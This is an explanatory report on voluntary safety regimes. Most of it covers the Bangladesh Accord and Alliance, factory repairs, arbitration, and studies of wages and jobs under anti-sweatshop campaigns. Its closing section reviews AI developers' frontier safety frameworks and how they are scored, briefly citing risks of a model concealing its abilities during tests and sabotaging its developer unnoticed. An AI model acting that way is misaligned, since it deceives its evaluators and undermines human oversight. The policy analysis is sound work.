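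This is a fair correction, but members owed these duties to each other and to their own organisation. If Walmart had paid its fees but cut the prices it paid a supplier until the supplier could not afford sprinklers, no union could have taken Walmart to arbitration. The other members might have objected, but they had the same interest in low prices. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) rejected the Alliance for this reason, arguing that a safety programme needs worker representatives with legal power to enforce it and a real share in decisions. The Consortium had helped to write the Accord's forerunner and was a witness to the Accord.

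The Accord probably made the Alliance stricter. Students and labour groups kept comparing the two, and the Alliance responded by adding its advisory labour committee. At the committee's request, it adopted a right to refuse dangerous work in April 2014. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) limited this right to cases of "imminent and serious danger" to the worker's life, which made it narrower than the Accord's. The ILO helped the two schemes agree on common inspection standards based on Bangladesh's building code. They accepted each other's inspections at factories that supplied members of both, about half of the Alliance's total.

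### Two claims against brands

In 2016 the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI filed claims against two brands under the Accord's arbitration clause, one on 8 July and the other on 11 October. They alleged that each brand had failed to make its suppliers complete repairs on time and to negotiate terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. They asked for orders requiring the brands to help pay for the repairs.

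Under the Accord, a dispute had to go first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitration. But the committee had equal numbers of company and union members, and its neutral chair declined to vote, so there was no majority. Both brands argued that without a decision the unions had nothing to appeal. If this argument had succeeded, company members could have blocked any claim by voting together whenever the chair abstained.

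A tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague rejected the argument on 4 September 2017 and allowed both cases to proceed. It also ruled that the public could learn the outline of the cases but not the brands' names, because it accepted that the companies had a legitimate interest in protecting their reputations. The brands therefore avoided much of the public embarrassment that had moved Nike to act in the 1990s, and faced mainly legal and financial pressure.

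The tribunal had scheduled hearings for March 2018, but both brands settled first. The unions announced the first settlement on 15 December 2017, in a statement reproduced in *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2017). They said it would provide substantial funds for repairs, but the amount is confidential. In January 2018 the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. The unions ended both claims that July, saying the brands had fulfilled the settlements.

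The $2 million averages at most about $13,300 per factory, which may cover little of the work in a building that needs sprinklers and fire doors. The threat of a ruling may have mattered more. When the unions filed the second claim, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs. Over the following year, one supplier's repairs went from about half complete to more than 90 per cent complete. Croucher and colleagues took the cases as evidence that the Accord's legal force was the main reason for its success. The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* quoted three lawyers from Herbert Smith Freehills who warned companies to consider the "potentially far-reaching impact" of signing.

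Because both brands settled, no tribunal decided how much a brand must pay to make repairs "financially feasible". Arbitration was also expensive. The unions' lawyers reportedly worked for free, but the federations had to cover the other costs, which Bangladeshi unions could hardly have paid alone. When brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, they added mediation as a cheaper option and named The Hague as the place of arbitration, which the first version had not specified.

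### Repairs, delays and factories cut off

By March 2018 the Accord's inspectors had found 131,953 hazards in its 1,621 current factories and verified that 97,235 of them, or 74 per cent, had been fixed. These figures come from the 2018 report in which Anner also studied falling prices. Ahlquist and Mosley put the share at nearly 90 per cent by later in 2018, but they counted only hazards found in each factory's first inspection.

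Some of the improvements were large. In 2013, 97 per cent of factories had lockable or collapsible gates that could block exits, a hazard that had killed workers at Tazreen. By March 2018, 96.5 per cent of factories had fixed the problem. Inspectors also identified 50 buildings so weak that workers had to leave temporarily. The number of factories in multi-purpose buildings like Rana Plaza fell from 155 to 79.

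Most factories took much longer than the Accord allowed. In March 2018, 1,247 were behind schedule, and 823 still had no fire alarm system that met the standard. Workers in many buildings had therefore spent most of the five years exposed to a serious hazard that inspectors had already reported.

The Alliance covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers, according to Boudreau. It carried out more than 900 inspections, some at factories that the Accord also covered. When it closed in December 2018, it reported that 428 factories had completed every important repair in their plans. The two schemes' repair figures are not directly comparable, because the Accord counted individual hazards and the Alliance counted factories that had completed these repairs.

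The Alliance cut off suppliers more often than the Accord did. It suspended 179 factories, while the Accord had ended business with 96 by March 2018 despite covering more than twice as many. This could mean that the Alliance enforced its rules more strictly or that it gave up on struggling factories sooner. In either case, the company-run scheme did punish suppliers. A suspended factory lost all the members' orders at once, whereas a factory that Nike dropped could look for work from Nike's competitors.

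Workers noticed that safety had improved. Sarah Ashwin, Naila Kabeer and Rachel Alexander surveyed 1,500 Bangladeshi garment workers at home, where their managers could not listen, and reported the results on an LSE blog. Among workers at factories in the Accord or the Alliance, 96 per cent said they felt safe and 90 per cent said they could refuse to enter a building that seemed dangerous. The researchers also interviewed 152 factory managers, who called the schemes almost a licence to export.

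None of the managers reported receiving a loan or other help with repairs, even though Accord members had promised to make the repairs affordable. The Clean Clothes Campaign replied that by October 2018 factories and brands had signed 1,645 plans for financing repairs, and that only 127 factories had asked for help. Alexander answered that some factories did not want to report a lack of support in case it damaged their relationship with a buyer. Some had also found the loans too expensive or the paperwork too difficult. A supplier that signed a plan to pay for everything itself may therefore have had little choice. As prices fell after 2013, the repairs also took up a larger share of its earnings.

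The Alliance did better at getting money to workers when unsafe factories closed. It paid them up to two months' wages from its own fund, often within days, and left the employer to pay another two months. Under the Accord, unions negotiated with employers, who owed more but were often slow to pay. Workers at one of eight factories that shut had received everything they were owed, and workers at three others had received two to three months' pay. The other four cases were unresolved when Donaghey and Reinecke completed their study. Even some unionists who had signed the Accord preferred the Alliance's speed.

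The Accord gave workers more help against retaliation than the Alliance did. After union members at Dress and Dismatic, a Dhaka factory, reported an overloaded floor, managers forced nine workers to resign. The Accord investigated for six months and ordered their reinstatement with back pay, and the factory complied in December 2015. At BEO Apparel, a supplier to the German discounter Lidl, managers dismissed 48 workers who had attended a meeting the Accord had called. Attackers later beat union members with iron bars in front of the Accord's negotiators. The owner closed the factory instead of taking the workers back, although they received severance pay.

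Both schemes corrected many dangerous conditions, and by late 2016 there had been no other disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza in a Bangladeshi clothing factory. But it is hard to tell from comparing their results how much the Accord's legal force contributed. Brands chose which scheme to join, and those willing to accept arbitration may have been more committed to begin with. The schemes also shared standards and many factories, and the Alliance might have done less without the Accord to match.

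### A randomised trial in Alliance factories

Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, measured the effect of one Alliance programme. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce the law. The Alliance decided to enforce it on its members' suppliers.

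The programme began with two days of training for two workers and two managers from each committee. Each committee then wrote an action plan, and for six months the Alliance checked by email, phone and factory visits whether the committee had carried it out. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension.

The Alliance could not start everywhere at once, so in 2017 Boudreau randomly chose which factories would go first. Of 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers, 41 entered the programme and 43 waited until the study was over. Her team visited each factory at the start, after about five months and after about ten. The main comparison was:

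Later result = α + β × programme + θ × starting result + batch effect + error

"Programme" is 1 for factories that Boudreau assigned to go first and 0 for the rest, so β is the estimated effect. The batch effect accounts for differences between the six groups in which factories entered the study. Random assignment prevented better-run factories from selecting themselves into the programme.

Almost every factory formally had a committee at the start, but only 15 per cent of committees had ever assessed their factory's risks. By the second visit, 56 per cent of committees in the programme group had done so, compared with 15 per cent in the other group. Overall compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. An index of safety conditions and awareness rose by about 0.16, mostly because factories did better on a checklist that researchers completed on the factory floor. For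 example, workers were more likely to have guards on their machines. Factory clinics had about 15 per cent fewer visits, but this estimate is based on 62 factories and could be due to chance.

The programme improved safety with no detectable effect on wages, employment or productivity. It did not speed up major building repairs, which often needed large investments. Workers' reported job satisfaction fell at first, but by the third visit it had recovered at well-managed factories, which had also made most of the safety gains. Compliance was still higher at that visit, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

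The trial also found mistakes by the Alliance's own monitors. At 13 of the 36 programme factories that had taken part by the second visit, the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance had recorded that it had. A few factories had falsified the record, and in others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

The Alliance helped pay for the study, but no funder could review or block the paper before it circulated. The waiting factories were under the Alliance's ordinary supervision, so the trial measured the effect of closer enforcement, not the whole scheme. No worker died at any of the factories during the trial, which was too small to test whether committees prevent rare disasters. But the trial is good evidence that companies can improve safety without a union contract if they check closely and suppliers believe they will lose orders if they don't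 comply. Gap, an Alliance member, had a similar result when it threatened to drop factories.

### Pay, overtime and unions

Neither scheme tried to raise wages or limit working hours. Workers told the LSE researchers that pay was still low, overtime still compulsory and managers still abusive. This matches the pattern in ordinary audits, where fire exits improve more than freedom of association, though the safety gains under these schemes were much larger.

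The Accord could protect union members when managers punished them for raising safety problems, but it had no general power to make a factory recognise a union or bargain over pay. When Rana Plaza collapsed, only 65 of about 1,500 Accord factories and 21 of 598 Alliance factories had unions. More unions formed in the next two years, partly because of foreign pressure on the government, but in 2015 officials rejected 73 per cent of applications to register new ones. The 2018 Accord added a commitment to freedom of association, but only as far as workers need it to protect their own safety.

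Even the schemes' safety inspections did not originally cover boilers, and in July 2017 labour groups were still calling for the Accord to include them.

### Who controls the inspections now

Factory owners had no vote on the Accord's steering committee, although they could lose their largest customers because of its inspections. Their trade association, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association, had a seat on the Alliance's board until its president resigned in July 2015. Some owners complained that brands had never paid enough towards repairs. The government said its own inspectors were ready to take over.

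In May 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to stop work by that November. The Supreme Court suspended the order, and a year later the Accord's steering committee signed a memorandum with the owners' association, agreeing to close its Bangladesh operation in 2020 and hand over to a new body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* blamed the closure on owners who had lost orders because they endangered workers, and on their allies in government. The Campaign had signed the Accord as a witness and was not neutral, and owners who had paid for repairs without help had a legitimate grievance.

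Unions, brands and factory owners sit on the Council's board, and it operates by their mutual consent, according to the International Accord's *CSSP Bangladesh Agreement* (2023). This gives owners a say over inspections of their own factories, which the Accord's founders had deliberately denied them, but it may also make them more willing to cooperate. The Council's founding articles, which the International Accord (2023) published, provide for a public database of inspection reports and an independent complaints process.

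The brands still had legal obligations after the change. In mid-2021, when the renewed Accord was about to expire, brands and unions extended it for three months (Nova and Gutierrez, *Update on the Bangladesh Accord*, 2021). That August they agreed on a binding successor, the International Accord, which they planned to expand to other countries (Nova and Gutierrez, *WRC Welcomes Successor Worker Safety Agreement to Bangladesh Accord*, 2021). The Council now inspects factories in Bangladesh, while the International Accord sets out the brands' obligations. After an earthquake there, the Council's engineers checked factories that had reported cracks or injuries, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*.

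The International Accord also has a programme in Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises fire had killed more than 250 people. Croucher and colleagues were concerned that brands could escape the original agreement by moving their orders out of Bangladesh. Including Pakistan partly addresses this concern, though brands can still move orders to countries that the programme does not cover.

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a less demanding successor, Nirapon. This locally managed organisation monitors safety and was still operating in mid-2023.

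Brands and unions renewed the International Accord in November 2023. The current term ends on 31 December 2026 and renews automatically until the end of 2029, according to the Accord's *A Guide for Potential Signatories* (2024). Its *Accord Info Pack for Signatories 2026* (2026) calls this the longest commitment in the Accord's history.

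## Whether the campaigns raised wages or cost jobs

Sprinklers, shorter hours and higher wages make a factory more expensive to run. Some economists have long warned that if campaigners push costs up, brands will buy elsewhere and workers will lose jobs that were better than their alternatives. The most detailed test comes from Indonesia in the 1990s, where pay rose sharply at the factories that campaigners had targeted. Researchers still disagree about whether jobs disappeared as well.

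### The jobs objection

*Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) names two prominent critics of the campaigns. Jagdish Bhagwati, a Columbia University economist, argued that companies under pressure to pay a living wage might employ fewer people, leaving the others with worse jobs or none. Nicholas Kristof, a New York Times columnist, argued that the world needs more sweatshops because they offer hundreds of millions of people their only way out of rural poverty.

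Benjamin Powell, an economist at Texas Tech University, argued on the economics website Econlib that a firm won't pay a worker more than she brings in after its other costs. If that amount is $2.50 an hour, the firm loses money by paying her $2.51 and will lay her off. But a worker who earns well below that amount could get a raise without losing her job.

Powell and David Skarbek also compared reported sweatshop wages with average incomes. According to Econlib, the wages matched or exceeded the average in 9 of 11 countries, and for a 70-hour week they were double the average in Cambodia, Haiti, Nicaragua and Honduras. Much of that advantage comes from the long hours. A worker who earned double the average in 70 hours would earn only about 14 per cent more than the average if they worked 40 hours at the same hourly rate.

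Comparing employers avoids some of this problem. Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern concluded that foreign-owned and subcontracting manufacturers in poor countries tend to pay more than local firms, according to NBER's *Multinationals, Wages, and Working Conditions in Developing Countries*.

Campaigners usually replied, as they did over university sweatshirts, that doubling wages would barely change the retail price. In a 2006 column excerpted in Mankiw's *In Praise of Sweatshops* (2006), Kristof countered that factory closures in Namibia suggested respectable wages were already unprofitable there. Pressure to raise pay, he argued, would give companies another reason to avoid Africa.

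Both sides can be right about the arithmetic. In the invented shirt factory described earlier, doubling wages would add 80 cents to a $4 shirt. A shopper paying $25 might hardly notice, but the factory made only 30 cents of profit on each shirt. It would go out of business unless the brand paid it more, but brands have often pushed suppliers' prices down.

Economic theory does not settle the matter either. David Card and Alan Krueger argued that a minimum wage need not reduce employment where the labour market is imperfect. For example, a factory that faces little competition for workers may pay them less than the value of what they produce, and could afford to raise their wages without cutting jobs.

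### How Harrison and Scorse compared the factories

Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse used Indonesia's annual manufacturing survey, which is compulsory for firms with more than 20 employees and covered about 13,000 firms in 1990. They studied the years from 1990, when the survey began recording exports, to 1996, the year before a currency crisis.

Campaigners had concentrated on factories that made textiles, clothing and shoes for foreign brands. The researchers therefore compared exporters and foreign-owned plants in those industries with exporters and foreign-owned plants in other industries. They used difference-in-differences, the method that researchers later applied to lean production at Nike's suppliers:

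Effect = (targeted plants' pay in 1996 − their pay in 1990) − (comparison plants' pay in 1996 − their pay in 1990)

The table gives the average annual pay of production workers from their 2005 article, in 1996 dollars.

| Type of plant | 1990 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters in textiles, clothing and footwear | $623 | $886 | +$263 |
| Exporters in other industries | $824 | $905 | +$81 |
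| Foreign-owned in textiles, clothing and footwear | $756 | $967 | +$211 |
| Foreign-owned in other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | +$101 |
| Domestic in textiles, clothing and footwear | $459 | $613 | +$154 |
| Domestic in other industries | $483 | $661 | +$178 |

The estimated effect for exporters is $182 ($263 − $81), or 29 per cent of what workers at the targeted plants had earned in 1990. The estimate for foreign-owned plants is $110, which could be due to chance. Domestic plants in the sweatshop industries, which had no foreign customers for campaigners to pressure, gained slightly less than domestic plants elsewhere.

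The table also supports part of the economists' case. Clothing and shoe factories with foreign owners or customers paid more than domestic ones even in 1990, before most of the campaigning.

This calculation assumes that pay at both groups of plants would have risen by the same amount without the campaigns. That is doubtful because the Indonesian government was raising the legal minimum wage in the same years. The targeted exporters paid less to begin with, so a higher minimum would have forced larger raises on them even if nobody had campaigned.

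### Separating the campaigns from the minimum wage

Indonesia's minimum wage rose partly because of American pressure. Between 1987 and 1995, American groups filed seven petitions asking the US government to withdraw Indonesia's tariff preferences over its record on labour rights, including the right to organise. The US government threatened to do so. Indonesia's government responded mainly by raising the minimum wage. It also eased some restrictions on unions, but did not carry out the wider reform the petitioners wanted.

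The minimum roughly doubled in real terms, from about $400 a year in 1990 to nearly $800 in 1996. It applied to every industry, which gave Harrison and Scorse a way to separate its effect from that of campaigns aimed at only a few. *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, their 2004 draft, measured how far each plant had to raise its pay to reach the new minimum:

Gap = log(minimum wage in 1996) − log(plant's average wage in 1990), or zero if the plant already paid more

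They then estimated an equation that, in its simplest form, was:

Wage growth = α + 0.518 × gap + β × targeted + other plant characteristics + error

"Targeted" is 1 for an exporter or foreign-owned plant in the sweatshop industries and 0 otherwise, so β is the extra wage growth at those plants that the minimum wage does not explain. A plant that paid $623 in 1990 had a gap of about 0.25 to an $800 minimum, so the equation attributes wage growth of about 13 per cent (0.518 × 0.25) to the minimum wage. A plant that already paid $824 had no gap, so the equation attributes none of its wage growth to the minimum.

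After this adjustment, wages at targeted plants grew 9 to 14 per cent more than at other plants over the six years, or 12 to 17 per cent more when the researchers also allowed for differences in plant size, capital and workers' education. Estimates from year-to-year changes were higher, at 20 to 25 per cent over six years for exporters. Across manufacturing, the minimum wage raised production workers' real pay by about 25 per cent.

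If a boom in demand for clothes and shoes had produced the same pattern, the pay of skilled staff should also have grown faster at the targeted plants, but it did not. The plants did not cut workers' other benefits to pay for the raises.

Harrison and Scorse's 2005 article used a narrower comparison. It compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in districts where contractors for Nike, Reebok and Adidas had drawn media attention with similar plants elsewhere in the same industries. Real wages rose by an extra 20 to 25 per cent in the targeted districts. This is better evidence than the comparison between industries, because all of these plants sold into the same markets. The article's main text credits the minimum wage with a rise of about 25 per cent, but its conclusion gives 35 per cent.

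The final version, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), compared firms in targeted regions or sectors with other firms and again reported large real wage increases.

### Jobs, profits and closures

Employment at the targeted plants grew. Between 1990 and 1996, the average exporter in textiles, clothing and footwear grew from 404 production workers to 766, while the average exporter in other industries shrank from 400 to 297. The targeted plants might have grown even faster without the campaigns, but regressions that controlled for other influences also showed no significant job losses.

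In both the draft and the 2005 article, Harrison and Scorse estimated that the minimum wage reduced production workers' employment by as much as 10 percentage points across manufacturing. Blattman (2010), in *Do anti-sweatshop campaigns reduce employment?*, drew attention to the 2005 article's finding that the campaigns did not reduce employment. A reader replied that the article still attributed job losses to the minimum wage on its last page.

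One reason for the difference may be that the minimum wage applied to every plant, including those with poor customers and thin margins, while campaigners targeted suppliers to rich brands. According to Nike, factory labour made up about 4 per cent of the cost of a $90 shoe in 1998.

The published paper also reported lower investment, lower profits and more closures among smaller plants. The earlier draft had found a higher risk of closure only at larger plants. It estimated that clothing or shoe exporters with at least 100 workers were 2 percentage points more likely to close in a given year between 1990 and 1996, and 4 to 5 points more likely in data that ran to 1999. About 10 per cent of all plants closed each year. The draft found no link between a plant's wage growth and its risk of closing, so the higher wages may not have caused these closures.

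Surviving plants hired enough people to make up for the jobs lost at plants that closed. But the survey counted each plant's workers and did not follow individuals, so it does not show whether surviving plants hired the people who had lost their jobs.

Tim Harford, a Financial Times columnist, wrote in May 2010 that the published paper had forced him to rethink his assumptions, according to Middlebury's *MIIS Professor’s Article Convinces Financial Times Columnist to Rethink Economics of Sweatshops*.

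Makioka (2021) challenged the result in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, finding that activism had reduced employment at multinational companies in Indonesia. He argued that earlier research had missed this because it did not account for differences between the targeted firms and the firms it compared them with.

In Harrison and Scorse's data, foreign-owned plants in the sweatshop industries averaged 738 production workers in 1990, while those in other industries averaged 289 and paid twice as much. Plants that differ this much may grow at different rates for reasons unrelated to any campaign. Comparing districts within the same industries reduces this problem but does not remove it, since campaigners may have picked the districts with the largest and fastest-growing suppliers. The wage gain in Indonesia is therefore better established than the claim that it did not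 reduce employment.

### Bangladeshi workers after Rana Plaza

After the 2013 collapse, Bangladesh raised its minimum wage for garment workers, brands set up the Accord and the Alliance, and some buyers became more reluctant to use subcontractors. These changes happened at about the same time, so researchers have mostly measured their combined effect.

Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey. In the first quarter of 2013, just before the Rana Plaza collapse, 37 per cent of women in the garment industry reported abuse. Standard theory predicts that employers who have to spend more on safety will pay lower wages, because workers will accept less money for a safer job.

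The 2020 draft of *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, by Bossavie, Cho and Heath, seemed to confirm this for women. The researchers compared garment workers with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other industries whose wages and conditions had followed a similar path before the disaster. Working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages were 20 per cent higher than in the comparison industries in 2013, about level in 2015 and 25 per cent lower in 2016. By then women were working 3.4 more hours a week.

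In the published version, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, they changed the comparison. They used a triple difference:

Effect = (garment workers' change − other workers' change, in districts with most of the export factories) − (the same difference in other districts)

This estimate excludes any change that affected all workers in the export districts or all garment workers in the country. By this measure, working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10 per cent.

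The two versions differ less on wages than they first appear to. The draft also put women's wages 11 per cent above those in the comparison industries, averaged over the years after the disaster, though this could have been due to chance. The published version has a similar average, which could hide a fall in the later years. The improvement in conditions is the most reliable finding because it appears under both methods. The wage result depends more on the choice of comparison, and the higher legal minimum wage could account for some or all of any gain.

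The effect on jobs is harder to judge. Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, also used a synthetic control. They estimated that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3 per cent fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3 per cent fewer garment jobs by 2017, than it would otherwise have had. In *The Rana Plaza Disaster and Its Aftermath*, Powell (2025) presented the same research as a test of his long-standing objection to anti-sweatshop campaigns.

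These losses are relative to what would have happened without the response, and do not mean that more than a quarter of workers were dismissed. In their draft, Bossavie and colleagues saw no noticeable fall in total garment employment after the collapse, although the number of factories registered with the owners' association dropped. The estimated losses could be consistent with this if employment stopped growing. Employment had grown by an average of 15.5 per cent a year since the early 1980s, which no industry can sustain indefinitely, so the estimate depends heavily on the growth assumed in the synthetic control.

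Some of the closures were also intended. A workshop in a building that might collapse should not stay open as it is, even if its workers need the wages. If the job losses are as large as Grier and colleagues estimate, they still seriously harmed people who could not find similar work.

### A trial of factory jobs in Ethiopia

The objection that campaigns cost jobs depends on factory work being better than the alternatives. Comparing average wages can't establish this, because people who take factory jobs may differ from those who don't. Blattman and Dercon tested it in *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health* by randomizing which applicants at five Ethiopian firms were offered jobs.

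The firms had many more applicants than vacancies, which made a lottery possible. One group received job offers, another received a $300 cash grant and a week of business training, and a control group received neither, according to *Ethiopia*, a summary by CDEP, a Columbia University research centre.

The factory jobs offered more hours and steadier work, but the pay was low and the conditions were risky. A job offer doubled people's exposure to industrial work, but most of them quit within months. After a year, people offered the jobs were no more likely to be employed than the control group and earned no more, and factory work had significantly increased their health problems. The grant and training raised earnings by 33 per cent.

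These results undermine the claim that such jobs are plainly the best option available. If they had been, fewer people would have left, and those who received an offer should have ended up better off. But applicants mostly took the jobs to get through a setback, so closing the factories could still have hurt them by removing a fallback. *The sweatshop dilemma* (Harford, 2016) concluded that both sides were partly right, since the jobs were hazardous and badly paid but workers could use them to their advantage.

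The trial compared individuals in places where the factories already existed, so it could not show how a new factory affects a town. More competition for workers might raise pay even for people who never work at the factory. The trial also did not test a campaign. Its results suggest that losing an average factory job may hurt workers less than critics of the campaigns assume, at least where people can find other work or start a business.

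### What raised the wages

Indonesian employers had little legal reason to obey the minimum wage. In the mid-1990s the fine for underpaying was about $50, and in 1995 fewer than 40 per cent of domestically owned plants paid production workers the minimum on average, compared with 70 per cent of foreign-owned ones. Harrison and Scorse's draft used a simple model of this choice, in which an employer underpays if:

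(1 − chance of detection) × saving from underpaying > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a factory saves $50,000 a year by underpaying 500 workers by $100 each, and has an even chance of being caught. Its expected saving is $25,000 and its expected fine is $25. If it would also lose a $1 million contract with a brand when caught, the expected penalty rises to about $500,000, and the factory can expect to lose money by underpaying.

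The draft's wage estimates fit this explanation. A 1 per cent larger gap between wages and the minimum wage led to a raise of about 0.5 per cent at the average plant, but 1 per cent at targeted exporters. Better compliance with the minimum wage accounted for all of the targeted exporters' extra wage growth. On this evidence, the campaigns raised wages largely by getting factories to obey a minimum wage law that the government barely enforced.

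Codes and audits are much harder to credit for the Indonesian wage gains. Nike had a code and outside auditors for part of this period, and these may have helped pass the pressure on to suppliers. But Harrison and Scorse measured where campaigners had focused, not which factories had a code or how often auditors came. In Nike's later records, most suppliers' grades stayed the same or fell after years of audits. Public pressure on brands that bought heavily in a few districts, combined with a rising legal minimum wage, explains the gains better than inspections do.

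Conditions in Indonesia were also unusually favourable. Exports roughly doubled as a share of manufacturing output between 1990 and 1996, and Nike's share of the world footwear market grew by almost half during the decade. Factories could raise wages while hiring because orders were increasing. Pay in the targeted factories also started so low that suppliers could raise it a good deal before reaching the average for Indonesian manufacturing.

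Six years may be too short to see the full effect on jobs. By 2005 Nike was already moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia. Harrison and Scorse themselves doubted that campaigns would work as well in industries with thin margins and no famous brands. Evidence from Vietnam suggests that the type of employer matters. *Wage and Employment of Japanese Multinational Enterprises in Vietnam* (Hjort, Saito and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the country raised its minimum wage in 2011, Vietnamese-owned firms cut jobs significantly, while multinationals' employment rose very slightly.

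## What AI developers' safety policies promise and how they are checked

Like the clothing brands of the 1990s, the companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules for themselves. These rules, called frontier safety frameworks, are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from the models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or working against its developer without the staff noticing. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

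At first, outsiders had to judge these policies mostly by what the companies published. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their offices, though the companies still decide which evaluators to admit and can stop some of the evidence from being published.

### What a framework contains

A safety framework consists largely of conditional promises. The developer names a dangerous ability, sets a capability threshold that marks when a model has it, and lists the safeguards that must be in place by then. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer might have to add filters that block such requests and guard the model more closely against theft.

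*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a complete framework would include. The developer should look for unfamiliar risks as well as known ones, state how much risk it will accept, describe its safeguards in advance, and name who makes decisions and who checks them. If it can't get the safeguards working, it should stop developing or releasing the model. The researchers argue that AI developers can't count on learning from accidents, which helped make aviation safer, because some possible harms are irreversible or global. A model might also conceal its abilities during tests.

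Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four main thresholds. One concerns misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep its existing filters, access controls and security measures, or stronger ones |
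| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more kinds of use and propose policies to governments |
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' behaviour, its own monitoring and the level of risk |
| Automated research | Do the work of all Anthropic's researchers, or help double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, fund ambitious security research and get outside review of its reports |

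Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

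### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), which had hoped to start a "race to the top", OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were also voluntary. By the time Stelling and colleagues did their study, twelve companies had published frameworks. Some governments have since built on these frameworks, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one.

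### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and her co-authors did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published the quotations and reasoning behind each score. They adapted the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median.

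| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The 54 per cent figure is useful because it is based on practices that at least one AI company has already promised in writing, not on what a nuclear regulator would demand. The gap is widest in governance, even though companies can borrow governance methods from other industries and don't have to wait for new science. Seven of the twelve companies, for example, scored zero on involving internal auditors.

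All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Most scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Companies also tended to write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that they broke a promise.

The scores rate documents, so a careless company with a well-written policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged this, and also that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and researchers with other priorities might have chosen or weighted the criteria differently. The low scores may also partly reflect how new the field is compared with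 aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their procedures.

### What companies could show they had done

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came somewhat closer to assessing what companies actually do. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, help people recognise AI-generated content and publicly report their models' limitations.

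Because the commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company got one point for each indicator if the researchers could find something it had published by the end of 2024 showing that it had done what it promised. They ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points) and Apple came last with 13 per cent (4 points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. They averaged 17 per cent in that category, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

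A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Just one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it. Some signatories also did little model development of their own, so the promise to protect weights barely applied to them. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

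The scores could also be too high, because a company could earn a point with its own account of what it had done, and the researchers had no inside access to verify it. They also could not tell whether the company would have done the same without the promise. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show compliance and require companies to publish it, perhaps within six months.

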